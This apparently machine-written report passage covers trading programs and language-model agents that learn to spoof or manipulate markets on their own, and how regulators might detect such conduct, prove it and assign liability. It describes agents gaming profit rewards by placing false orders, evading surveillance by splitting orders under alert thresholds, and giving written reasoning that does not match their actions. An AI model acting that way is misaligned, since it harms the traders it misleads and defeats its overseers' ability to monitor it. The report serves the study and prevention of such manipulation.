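The detector's 40% precision depends on how common spoofs were in the test data, where 3,350 of 66,524 orders (5%) were manipulated. The detector must have flagged about 7,900 orders, including about 4,700 honest ones, which is 7.5% of all honest orders. In the data that Lin and Yang used for contrastive training, only 0.03% of orders were manipulated, which is probably closer to the proportion in real trading. In a million orders with that proportion, the same detector would catch about 286 of 300 manipulated orders and wrongly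 flag about 75,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 260 would be correct.

This is somewhat too harsh, since a stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, and some of the flagged honest orders may have been close to a spoof that an analyst would have reviewed anyway. But it explains why hundreds of alerts about one trader are more useful than hundreds about different traders. An analyst who groups the alerts by trader can ignore the occasional false alarm that every trader produces.

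Researchers who invent spoofs also have to assume how the market responds. Lin and Yang inserted the trade that the false orders were meant to cause, but left the other traders' recorded behaviour unchanged. Byrd trained his recogniser in a simulated market so that other traders could react.

*Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) shows how hard it is to interpret a detector's results outside tests with planted manipulation. The study validated its method by inserting false orders into an hour of trading in the cryptocurrency Luna, then looked for real spoofing. It found anomalies easily in Luna but hardly any spoofing in the more volatile Bitcoin market. Bitcoin may have had less spoofing, or its volatility may have hidden it, and nobody can tell which without labels identifying the real spoofing.

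The computer scientist Michael Wellman expects people to use AI to manipulate markets. WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* reports his warning of an "arms race", in which a detector that works today may miss traders who have adapted.

### The same orders without an author

Detection can work much as before when a learning program placed the orders. A rule that looks for a large order, a trade and a cancellation still applies, and Byrd's recogniser gave high scores to a program that had learned to spoof, although it was trained on examples from a hand-written spoofer. A detector trained on prosecuted cases may do worse if learning programs settle on tactics that no prosecuted trader used, such as the steady buying in some of the simulations.

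It is harder to infer a purpose from orders when a learning program placed them. Leonard and colleagues accept that a regulator may infer intent from a pattern that appears to have no legitimate explanation. But a learning program may have tried the pattern, made money and repeated it. This does not make the orders legitimate, but the pattern no longer implies that a person intended it.

Some signs of manipulation also become weaker evidence. The FCA noted that Urra's large orders were often for the same number of contracts, whereas genuine hedges would vary in size with the risk. A learning program that picks from a fixed set of order sizes will repeat sizes whether or not it is manipulating the market.

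Effects-based rules only partly solve the problem because, according to Leonard and colleagues, British and EU cases nearly always involve the trader's purpose too in practice. A regulator could instead argue that a program's large orders were false because the program almost always withdrew them before they could trade. That argument would not require proof of anyone's state of mind.

| Evidence | If a person designed the tactic | If a system found it |
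|---|---|---|
| Order records | The pattern, its effect and some indication of purpose | The pattern and its effect |
| Messages | May state the aim | May show who noticed the tactic, and when |
| Source code | Contains the tactic | Contains the learning method, the menu of actions and the reward |
| Programmer | Can repeat the instructions | Can explain the reward and the tests |
| Training logs | Usually none | When the tactic appeared and what it earned |
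| Saved versions | Show the rules in force on the day | Show what the system had learned by that day |
| Replay | Confirms what the code already shows | Can test why the system placed the orders |

Source code loses the most value as evidence when a system found the strategy itself. Coscia gave his programmer simple rules, such as bidding for ten contracts if the market was two price steps wide, and a jury can follow a rule like that. A neural network's tactic is encoded in a large set of numbers that come from training rather than from a programmer. In 2019, Starkweather and Nelken expected that courts would be able to infer less from code as trading firms adopted such methods.

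### Reward functions and training logs

People still write the reward function, so it is the closest thing to an instruction. If the reward includes a payment that depends on the closing price, as in the benchmark simulations, the deployer gave the program an incentive to move that price, whether or not anyone realized it. A reward based only on profit is much weaker evidence, since almost every trading firm wants profit.

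Changes to the reward may be more revealing than the reward itself. If a firm removed a penalty for cancelled orders because earnings were poor, the record would include the date and probably the name of the person responsible, as it would if the firm had loosened a limit on cancellations. The firm may still have had an innocent reason, because such a penalty also hurts honest market makers.

Training logs record what a program tried, what it earned and how its estimates changed. The learner in the earlier example made $20 from each spoof, and its log would show its estimate for spoofing passing the $5 expected from patient market making on the third success. The log would also show that the program learned the tactic in training and nobody inserted it, which could protect an honest deployer from an accusation of designing the manipulation.

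If the tactic appeared in training before the firm launched the program, the firm had a chance to find it. The log cannot prove that anybody read it, but a record of who opened the training reports might, and so might a message in which an employee asked why profits had jumped.

### Replaying the system

A replay runs a saved copy of the program on recorded or simulated market data. Investigators would first give the copy the same data the program received on the day in question and check that it places the same orders. If it does, they can change one thing at a time and see how the orders change. None of the enforcement cases described earlier depended on a replay of a learning program, so it is unclear how much weight a court would give one.

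The most useful change is to stop prices and other traders from reacting to the program's orders. Someone who really wants to sell 20,000 shares would welcome this, because she could sell them without pushing the price down, but a spoofer would gain nothing from a false order, because it would mislead nobody. If the program then stops placing large orders, it was probably placing them for the reaction. If it keeps placing them or makes them larger, it probably had another use for them.

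If the program learns, investigators would have to let the copy keep learning in the market that does not react. A frozen copy keeps the estimates it had on the day. After twenty successful spoofs, the learner's estimate for the tactic in the example is $17.57, so a frozen copy would go on placing false orders even though they no longer earned anything. If the copy kept learning and each spoof earned nothing, the estimate would fall by a tenth each time. After 12 attempts it would be below $5, and the program would return to patient market making.

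Investigators could also train a new copy from scratch in a market where prices do not react to its trades. Mizuta did this with the genetic algorithm, and the pump and dump did not appear. If a tactic fails to appear there, that would be strong evidence that it depends on moving other traders. But programs that trade honestly also respond to their own effect on prices. One that splits a large sale to avoid depressing the price would stop splitting it if the price did not react. Investigators would therefore have to examine which orders disappeared, not just whether behaviour changed.

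The defence would probably attack the market model. Recorded prices already include the effect of the program's orders, so someone has to estimate what would have happened without them. Experts can disagree about that for years, as SEBI and Jane Street do about the Indian index. A replay would be more convincing if several models of how traders react all gave the same answer.

Even a convincing replay is evidence about the program, not about what any person knew. Investigators can learn more about the firm's conduct by running the version it launched through the tests it had at the time. If spoofing appears within an hour, the firm could easily have found it, but if it doesn't appear in thousands of runs, the firm has a good defence against a charge of poor supervision.

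### If nobody saved the version that traded

A replay requires the version of the program that placed the orders, and a program that keeps learning in the live market may change after every trade. Suppose the learner that values spoofing at $17.57 then loses $20 on each of four spoofs in a row, perhaps because other traders accept the false orders. Its estimate falls to $4.65, and it goes back to patient market making. If the exchange asks about the orders a month later and the firm hands over the current version, the replay will show honest market making. That will not match the order records, and investigators will have no way to find out why the program behaved differently.

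A firm could rebuild the lost version of the program if it had kept an earlier copy and a record of everything the program learned from afterwards, including its random choices. Without that record, investigators can only train new copies with the same code and reward. These may learn something else, because random trials affect which tactics a program finds. If 90 of 100 new copies learned to spoof, that would be good evidence that the set-up made spoofing likely and that the firm could have discovered this by testing. It would not show when the original program learned to spoof, or whether it did so before launch.

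Deployers of language-model agents may have less control over which evidence is preserved, because if another company runs the model, it may replace or withdraw the version that made the trades. The deployer can still keep the agent's instructions, input data, written reasoning and orders. Those records show what the agent did, but without the original model, investigators can't remove a tip or a false news story from the inputs and rerun the agent to see whether it would have traded anyway.

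## What regulators have seen in live markets and what their rules require

Investigators can replay a learning program only if the firm that ran it saved the right version, and whether it did depends partly on the rules the firm trades under. How much this matters depends on how many such programs are trading, which regulators know only roughly.

### How much trading firms leave to learning systems

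Trading firms have used machine learning for years, mostly to make forecasts. In 2023 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reported that proprietary trading firms in the Netherlands used it in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms, mainly to predict prices. A model that only forecasts can't learn to spoof, because it doesn't choose orders or get rewarded for their results. But spoofers exploit forecasts based on the order book, so this kind of machine learning has probably created more potential victims than potential manipulators.

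The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described a similar situation in Britain, where algorithmic trading firms in the busiest markets already improved the forecasts behind their strategies with established methods such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. Autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

More recent figures come from the Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the breakdown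 for agents.

| What the firm had deployed | Share of full responses | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of any kind | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Agents with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

These agents write code and draft messages to customers, among other tasks. Fewer than 10% of firms, ten at most, expected agents to execute trades, even counting planned deployments.

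The survey may still understate how much trading is automated in this way. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 87 of the 118 respondents were banks or insurers. The other 31 included payment companies and exchanges, so few can have been specialist trading firms. The Bank has since tried to broaden the sample. Counting firms also hides differences in size. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were a large market maker, it could account for a sizeable share of trading in some markets. A firm also might not describe a reinforcement-learning program that chooses order sizes as an "agent".

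Other reports suggest that large firms are cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Traders interviewed in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (2026) gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason for caution.

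Individuals face fewer obstacles. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* describes how a river scientist who had never traded built a trading system with an AI coding tool. The system reads news and social media and uses a language model to estimate probabilities. It trades around the clock without supervision on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The article also reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, are bots, and that AI agents run more than 30% of its wallets.

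Those figures are second-hand, and they measure accounts rather than trading volume. One person can own many wallets, and a bot may follow fixed rules. But the scientist's main complaint is fair, because the Bank and the FCA survey firms, and such a survey would not reveal a system like this one.

### Discovered manipulation in live markets

No regulator in the enforcement cases described earlier found that a program had arrived at the manipulation by itself. In most of the cases, people chose the tactics. Knight's and Citigroup's orders were accidents, and SEBI alleges a deliberate scheme in the Jane Street case, which is undecided.

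In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the UK financial system, described discovered manipulation as something that could happen. It wrote that advanced trading models might facilitate collusion or other manipulation, and that this might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It also suggested that a model could learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. The committee based the warning on the fact that some models learn while interacting with others and that their outputs are hard to explain. The simulations by Byrd and by Dou and colleagues give the warning some experimental support, but they are not observations of a real market.

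A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that no trading program has learned to manipulate a market. A case becomes public only if a surveillance team notices the orders, investigators work out how the program came to use the tactic, and a regulator publishes that finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 programs had learned to spoof, that one in five was investigated, and that one in five of those investigations led to a published finding that the program had learned the tactic. Each program would have a 4% chance of producing a known case, and the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.96^20, or 44%. With 100 such programs, it would be under 2%. On these assumptions, a lack of known cases would be strong evidence that the problem is not common, but only weak evidence that there aren't 20 such programs.

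The real chances may be lower, partly because cases take years. The SEC charged Athena about five years after the trading, so a program that began to manipulate prices in 2025 might not appear in an enforcement order until 2030. In the United States, a case of this kind would probably end in a supervision charge or no charge. A supervision order need not explain where the trading orders came from, and the one against J.P. Morgan Securities identified no manipulation.

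An American defendant would benefit from showing that its program had found the tactic on its own, because that would undermine the charge of intent. None of the defendants described earlier argued this, which gives the silence a little more weight. But most of those cases concern trading before 2017, when few firms could have blamed a learning program, and firms that settle rarely publish their defence.

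### What EU rules require of algorithmic traders

The main European duties are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on investment firms and trading venues. The article applies to algorithmic trading, which the directive defines broadly as trading in which a computer determines some aspect of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what size, with little or no human intervention. This definition would cover an investment firm's language-model agent as easily as a program like Coscia's.

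Firms must have controls that prevent erroneous orders and keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. They must also ensure that nobody can use the systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. The word "purpose" suggests a person misusing a program, but a firm would struggle to argue that its controls could ignore false signals no person intended, because the regulation defines manipulation mostly by its effects.

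A technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, sets out the details. Before launching an algorithm or substantially updating it, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must be designed to ensure, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch, and the firm must begin trading within preset limits, for example on the value of orders and the number of venues.

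RTS 6 does not require testing in a market where other traders react. Mizuta's comparison of markets with and without prices that react to orders suggests that a program tested only on recorded data could pass and then learn to spoof in the live market.

Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must have limits that block oversized or mispriced orders, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds. It must also have a kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", that can cancel all its unexecuted orders on every venue at once. For the switch to work, the firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

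The kill switch would have helped Knight, whose staff knew within minutes that something was wrong. But if a program has learned to spoof, the switch helps only after someone recognises the spoofing. RTS 6 separately requires firms to run automated surveillance of all their orders for signs of manipulation. The surveillance system must be able to replay past orders and must produce alerts by the next trading day, so a program could spoof all day before anyone saw the first alert. That delay is tolerable if the software recognises the tactic.

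High-frequency traders must also store every order, order change and cancellation in time sequence for five years. For each material change to trading software, firms must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

A program that keeps learning fits this part of the rules worst, because its behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The learner in the earlier example came to prefer spoofing to patient market making after only three successful spoofs. If each adjustment counted as a substantial update, a designated person would have to authorise every one, which is impossible for a program that learns from each trade. If no adjustment counted, the program could turn from a market maker into a spoofer under its original authorisation. A sensible firm would set a limit in between, for instance by freezing the program during the day and retesting it before each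 new version goes live. This would also produce the saved copies that investigators need for a replay. RTS 6 does not spell out such a procedure, nor does it explicitly require firms to keep training logs or past versions of a learned model.

Once a year, the firm's risk managers must assess and validate its algorithms and controls in a report that internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also review its surveillance system every year. If a trading program learns to manipulate the market on its own, the risk managers' report could be the most useful document, because it records what a named group of people reviewed and accepted on a particular date.

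| Duty under RTS 6 | Against a designed spoof | Against a spoof learned after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Can reveal the rule in the code | Nothing to find yet |
| Limits on order size and value | Little use if orders stay within them | The same |
| Kill switch | Works once someone notices | The same |
| Surveillance for manipulation | Works if the pattern is familiar | Works if the pattern is familiar |
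| Record of software changes | Names the author and the approver | May contain no entry |
| Annual assessment | May expose the tactic | May be the first review since the program learned it |

Article 17 of MiFID II applies to investment firms but not to most individuals. When a firm lets clients send orders to an exchange through its own connection, the firm must set limits for them and monitor their trading, much as American exchanges said Lek Securities should have done with Avalon. MiFID II also covers only financial instruments, which exclude most crypto tokens. The EU's newer crypto regulation forbids manipulating the tokens it covers, but does not impose comparable testing duties on people who trade them with bots.

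### The British and American equivalents

Britain kept the European rules on algorithmic trading when it left the EU. One of the rules Citigroup broke in 2022, on preventing erroneous orders and disorderly trading, came from Article 17. Britain also has the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes a named person responsible for each important area of a bank or investment firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

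Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, drew on that regime in a 2024 warning. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) summarised the cause of concern as an unconstrained profit-maximising function. Most of the simulations that produced manipulation also used such a function as the reward.

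The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), it does not propose new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. It found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who would deal with problems, and that others had no formal process for approving uses of AI. The survey found that firms had stronger controls before deployment than afterwards, when monitoring and periodic review were much less common, although a program that keeps learning needs stronger controls after deployment.

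Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, which could produce evidence about manipulation that trading programs discover on their own. Suppose a firm trains a market-making program, finds that it spoofs in the simulator, and fixes the reward before launch. Nobody has broken a rule and no exchange has a record of the spoofing, so no enforcement case would reveal it. If such an event counted as a near-miss, the FCA could learn how often training produces manipulation. It may not count, because catching a problem in testing arguably shows that the controls worked. Firms would also be reluctant to report their own programs as potential spoofers.

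The United States has no single equivalent of RTS 6. The Market Access Rule covers brokers' risk controls, and FINRA has published recommendations on testing and monitoring algorithms. Since 2017, FINRA has also required people at member firms to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam, if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares. If the strategy is a learning program, these people chose its reward and available actions, so at least one qualified person should be able to explain those choices.

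FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, comes closer to describing the mechanism in the simulations. It lists badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents because they could lead an agent to decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. It also mentions agents that act without human approval and decisions that are hard to trace. The report creates no new duties.

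In 2015 the CFTC proposed testing and risk-control requirements for algorithmic futures traders. It also sought access to their source code, which the industry strongly opposed. The Commission withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted three principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. These principles offer little protection against spoofing, because a successful spoof normally causes no disruption. Access to source code would also have revealed little about tactics a trading system had learned.

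### What regulators are working on

Most current work at the Bank of England concerns herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. Herding can cause a crash even if every trader is honest. A spoofer can profit in a calm market by deceiving one program at a time, so a measure against herding may do nothing to stop spoofing, and vice versa.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference in June 2026, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She worried that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger would amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original goals. The passage on trading does not mention manipulation.

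She proposed two remedies for study. The first was a market-wide kill switch that would stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown, but a manipulator who gains two cents a share would never trigger it. The second was to write public policy objectives into agents' objective functions, which could also reduce manipulation if firms found a way to measure harm to anonymous counterparties.

Breeden also said that relying on a human to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic and that more sophisticated systems of accountability might be needed. Hall took a different position in November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he again warned of collusive behaviour among trading agents, as well as volatility. But according to Legal 500, he did not ask for new regulations. He argued that delegation, and the risk that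 a delegate pursues something other than what was asked, are old problems that call for good governance and compliance with current rules. Applied to manipulation, his view is easier to defend in Britain and the EU, where the offence depends largely on effects and surveillance is compulsory, than in the United States.

Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It treated this mainly as a cyber and operational risk. Business Quarter's account of the committee's work describes agents that move deposits and investments so fast that firms and regulators have little time to respond, even when each system works as intended. The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited,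 and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority.

The Bank of England is also taking part in a simulation. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes a plan by central banks to put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. In April the Bank of England had told Parliament that its testing would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). With modest changes, such a market could show whether an agent told only to earn a good return starts to pump and dump, provided that its trades moved prices and the other agents reacted. The published description does not indicate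 that the project will look for this.

Two ideas from outside Britain bear more directly on responsibility. SEBI is planning guidelines for bots that change their own strategy, the kind of program RTS 6 handles least well. In October 2026 the CFTC's chairman raised the question of "know your agent", a phrase that echoes banks' "know your customer" checks. Knowing who is behind an agent would help investigators reach the deployer, as exchange records did with Coscia, but it would not show whether the orders were manipulative.

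| Work under way | Main concern | Possible use against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Breeden's speech | Stability | A reward that counts harm to others |
| Financial Policy Committee, November 2026 | Stability | Safeguards that grow with an agent's authority |
| Project Logos | Stability | A test market, if researchers adapted it |
| Hall's speeches | Stability and collusion | Personal accountability under existing rules |
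| FCA reports of near-misses | AI failures in general | Evidence of manipulation found in training |
| SEBI's planned guidelines | Bots that change strategy | Control over learning after launch |
| "Know your agent" | Identity | Finding the deployer |
| FCA's surveillance agent | Market abuse | Faster detection |

Only the project in the last row is aimed directly at catching abuse. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA plans a "market first responder agent" to oversee about 9,000 smaller firms that report their transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA's chief executive has described it as a way to tackle market abuse faster using a billion rows of data a day. Transaction reports record only completed trades, so the agent would also need order data to find spoofing.

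## Who is responsible when no person chose the strategy

An exchange can usually trace an order to the firm that sent it. If a program worked out the strategy by itself, it is less clear whether the firm or anyone in it has broken the law. That depends on which offence a regulator charges and on what people at the firm had seen.

### A month of spoofing that nobody ordered

Suppose a small trading firm, registered with the CFTC, buys a reinforcement-learning program from a software developer. The firm's head of trading rewards the program only for profit, trains it for two weeks in a simulator where other traders react to what it does, and switches it on. It trades share-index futures in Chicago and Frankfurt. Within days it has learned to place a large false order, trade on the other side and cancel the false order, which it does 500 times a day. At $20 a time, as in the earlier example,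 it makes $10,000 a day, four times what patient market making would have earned. For 20 trading days, the firm looks only at the profits. Then its surveillance software sends the head of trading an alert about the cancelled orders.

In a second version of the scenario, the firm uses a language-model agent with the same goal, built on another company's model. The possible defendants are the head of trading (the program's user), the firm, the developer and the company that supplied the model.

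### Purpose

Suppose a head of trading asks a program for profit, as any trading firm would, and the program places orders that look like spoofing. The American offence requires a person who intended to cancel those orders. Asking for profit doesn't show that intent, whereas the jury in Michael Coscia's spoofing trial heard that he had asked his programmer for something like a decoy.

A prosecutor could argue that the head of trading intended the likely results of using the system. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, notes that courts may presume that people intend the natural or probable consequences of their actions, and that some have asked only whether conduct was "intentional as opposed to accidental". If spoofing is profitable in a market, a capable learning system rewarded only for profit will probably spoof there.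 But the head of trading would have had to know that spoofing was profitable in this market, and its profitability depends on how strongly other traders react to false orders. The presumption also seems too weak for an offence that, according to the CFTC, requires more than recklessness.

The separate offence of price manipulation is even harder to prove. The CFTC must show that the accused acted in order to cause a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. Lawyers call this specific intent, because the person must want that result and not just mean to do the act that produced it. Scopino reports that members of Congress and CFTC officials have partly blamed this requirement for the Commission's difficulty in winning such cases.

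The developer sold a general learning method. To convict it of helping, prosecutors would have to show that it knew about the spoofing and wanted it to succeed. They failed to show this in Thakkar's case, although the function he built was far more suspicious. The company that supplied the language model is even further removed. Before the alert, nobody in the scenario intended the false orders.

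### Recklessness

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids using a manipulative device either intentionally or recklessly (Husch Blackwell lawyers, *Agents at the Gate*, LexBlog, 2026). Under that rule, the Commission could try to bring a case over the false orders without proving that anyone intended to deceive.

The court definitions of recklessness that Scopino collects require a danger that the defendant knew about or that was too obvious to miss. One appeals court described recklessness as "an egregious refusal to see the obvious, or to investigate the doubtful".

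The charge would therefore depend on how obvious it was that a program rewarded for profit might spoof. Research makes the danger harder to deny. Byrd published his spoofing experiment in 2022, and Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes an article in which the firm's lawyers cite such studies and advise financial institutions on compliance. The trading firm could answer that the studies used simulated markets and that no regulator has reported a live case. That defence would be reasonable if its staff had examined the simulator's results and found nothing strange, but poor if the simulator's logs were full of false orders that nobody had read.

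The developer's own tests may have shown that the program spoofs when it is rewarded only for profit, and the developer may have sold it without warning the firm. But Rule 180.1 applies to the use of a manipulative device, and the developer did not trade, so the Commission would probably have to charge the developer with assisting the firm.

In American share markets, regulators could bring a similar charge under section 10(b), but they would face an extra obstacle because federal appeals courts are sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018, *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*). The pump and dump that Mizuta's genetic algorithm discovered consisted entirely of real trades, so some courts might treat it as lawful even if a person had planned it.

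### What a firm can know

When an offence requires a state of mind, American courts decide whether a firm had it by looking at the firm's employees. According to Scopino, some appeals courts require one particular person to have had it, usually the one who committed the act, while others combine what several employees knew. Suppose an engineer has noticed that the firm's program cancels nearly all its large orders but doesn't know that this is a sign of spoofing, while the compliance officer knows the law but has never seen the orders. Only a court that combines their knowledge could find the firm culpable. Neither kind of court would count the program's estimate that a spoof is worth $17.57, because no employee has read it.

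One could instead treat the program as if it were an employee, since companies are responsible for what their employees do. Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, made a similar argument in 2011, writing that courts should be able to attribute scienter to trading platforms and their protocols. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) object that corporate crime depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. They add that even if a court pretended that an AI agent had intent, the agent's decisions would be too opaque to establish what that intent was.

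The objection about opacity is weaker for language-model agents, which may write out a plan to place an order and cancel it once the price moves. But an agent's written reasoning does not always match its actions, and a court that relied on such a plan would be convicting a firm based on text that no employee had written or read.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a more modest approach. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, it treats AI systems as agents without legal personality, whose conduct the law may attribute to developers, deployers, integrators or users. This would settle who is treated as having placed an AI system's orders, but not what that person or company must have known to be liable.

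### The duty to supervise

In the United States, the charge most likely to succeed against the firm is failure to supervise. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires diligent supervision, and a firm that looked only at profits for a month would struggle to show that its monitoring was diligent. Because the rule concerns the supervision of people, the CFTC would charge the firm with failing to supervise the employees who ran the program.

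Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued for this use of the rule, and two kinds of case support him. In the first, the currency dealers FXCM and FXDD ran platforms that filled a customer's order if the price had moved in the dealer's favour since the customer clicked, and rejected it if the price had moved in the customer's favour. The Commission found that both dealers had failed to supervise the employees responsible for the platforms, but did not accuse either of fraud. FXCM paid more than $14 million, including about $8.3 million for its customers. In the second, the Commission found the futures broker LFG in breach in 2001 because it had not asked about customers' orders that looked like wash trades, although the Commission concluded that they were not.

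These cases support the view that existing law is enough. The deployer chooses the program, keeps its profits and can see all its orders, so it should be responsible for them. Supervision charges let regulators hold it responsible without proving a guilty mind. In a statement on the FXCM case, O'Malia rejected the assumption that there can be "no violations absent a person holding the smoking gun".

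Other American officials have said that existing law covers AI. In April 2023 the heads of several federal agencies said that "existing legal authorities apply" to it, as Peterson and Nolette recount, but their statement was about discrimination and bias, and their agencies do not regulate trading. CFTC staff told registered firms much the same in December 2024, but according to LexBlog their letter did not address how offences that require intent apply to autonomous systems.

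The supervision cases are limited as precedents because LFG, FXCM and FXDD all settled, and no court decided whether the Commission had read its rule correctly. Scopino concedes that most decisions under the rule involved some other violation, and that the Commission might find it hard to win without one. Courts have also held that private parties cannot sue under the rule, so the traders the program misled could not use the rule to recover their losses.

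The problem is harder when the firm is diligent. If the firm had tested and monitored its program properly and the program had still spoofed for 20 days, the firm would have breached no duty. It would keep about $150,000 more than it would have earned from honest market making, all of it from misled traders. Scopino suggests negligence liability for registered users of automated systems, but that would not change this result, because the firm was not negligent.

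### Judging the trades by their effects

In Frankfurt, the firm could be liable from the first day under the EU's effects-based test, and it could not defend spoofing as an accepted market practice. The Market Abuse Regulation can also apply to individuals who took part in a company's decision to carry out the activity. The head of trading decided to launch the program but not to spoof, so a regulator would have to argue that the launch was the relevant decision. The developer and the model supplier placed no orders.

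Many scholars want American law to move in this direction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) argues that share markets could benefit from rules that depend less on traders' intent and directly promote market quality. Legal scholars such as Gina-Gail Fletcher had already raised concerns about how manipulation law applies to trading programs that learn to manipulate.

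*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, by the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti, argues that the European rules can fail to deter manipulation by AI, leaving the market to bear costs that the wrongdoers should pay. Manipulation is hard to detect because European trading is spread across many countries and exchanges, and self-learning systems make it harder. Azzutti proposes new liability rules, more power for the EU's markets authority, ESMA, and a role for private "bounty-hunters". Outsiders can find manipulation, as the private trader who reported Sarao did.

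A rule based on harm alone would be seriously flawed because honest trading also moves prices. The fund company whose program sold 75,000 futures contracts on 6 May 2010 probably moved the market far more than Sarao did that day, and nobody accused it of deception. If large sellers had to pay for the price changes they caused, pension funds would trade less or split their orders into even smaller pieces, and prices would reflect less of what they know.

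A conduct rule would avoid this problem by defining a false order from the program's record. A regulator could presume that large orders are misleading when they trade far less often than small ones from the same program, as Coscia's did, and let the firm rebut the presumption. An honest trader might do so by showing that the large orders were waiting at better prices farther from the market. The rule would not cover pump-and-dump schemes that use only real trades. Learning programs could also find harmful strategies that the rule allows. Byrd's guided learner satisfied its spoofing recogniser while the traders around it kept losing money, so regulators would have to revise the presumption as tactics changed.

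### After the alert

The head of trading might have been careless, but hardly reckless, to dismiss one alert about one cancelled order. But the alert in the scenario describes thousands of similar episodes. Suppose she reads it, asks an engineer how much the program would earn without the large orders, is told "a quarter as much", and leaves the program running for another 50 trading days.

She now knows that the program places large orders and almost always cancels them, and she has chosen to keep it running because those orders make money. A jury could find that she intends the cancellations as much as Coscia did, although she did not invent the tactic. Her question to the engineer would be evidence of purpose, like Athena's emails about its "golden goose". The firm would have the same problem, because most courts would treat her knowledge as the firm's.

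| Charge | Firm and head of trading before the alert | The same after she carried on | Developer and model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (US) | Not liable | Both probably liable | Only if they knew and meant to help |
| Rule 180.1 (US) | Possible if nobody read the test results | Both probably liable | Only for assisting, which again depends on knowledge |
| Failure to supervise (US) | Firm liable if its controls were inadequate | Firm almost certainly liable | No duty unless registered |
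| Market abuse (EU) | Firm liable, head of trading uncertain | Both liable, with a possible criminal charge | Unlikely |

The date of the alert would also affect how much money regulators could recover. The program made $200,000 before the alert and $500,000 after it. An American regulator could probably recover the later profits as the proceeds of intentional spoofing, but would need a supervision charge or proof of recklessness to recover any of the earlier ones.

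A well-meaning response could still leave the firm exposed to liability. Suppose she limits each order to 2,000 contracts and the alerts stop, but the profits stay the same. The program may have learned to spread its false orders over several prices, in sizes too small for the software to flag. She did not intend this, but she can no longer say that learned spoofing was a remote possibility, so it would be easier to prove that she was reckless the second time.

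### People who run their own agents

The user may instead be a private customer. Robinhood, an American broker, now lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate account and allow it to trade without asking them first. LexBlog reports that under Robinhood's terms the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades, which suggests the customer is also responsible for any legal violations.

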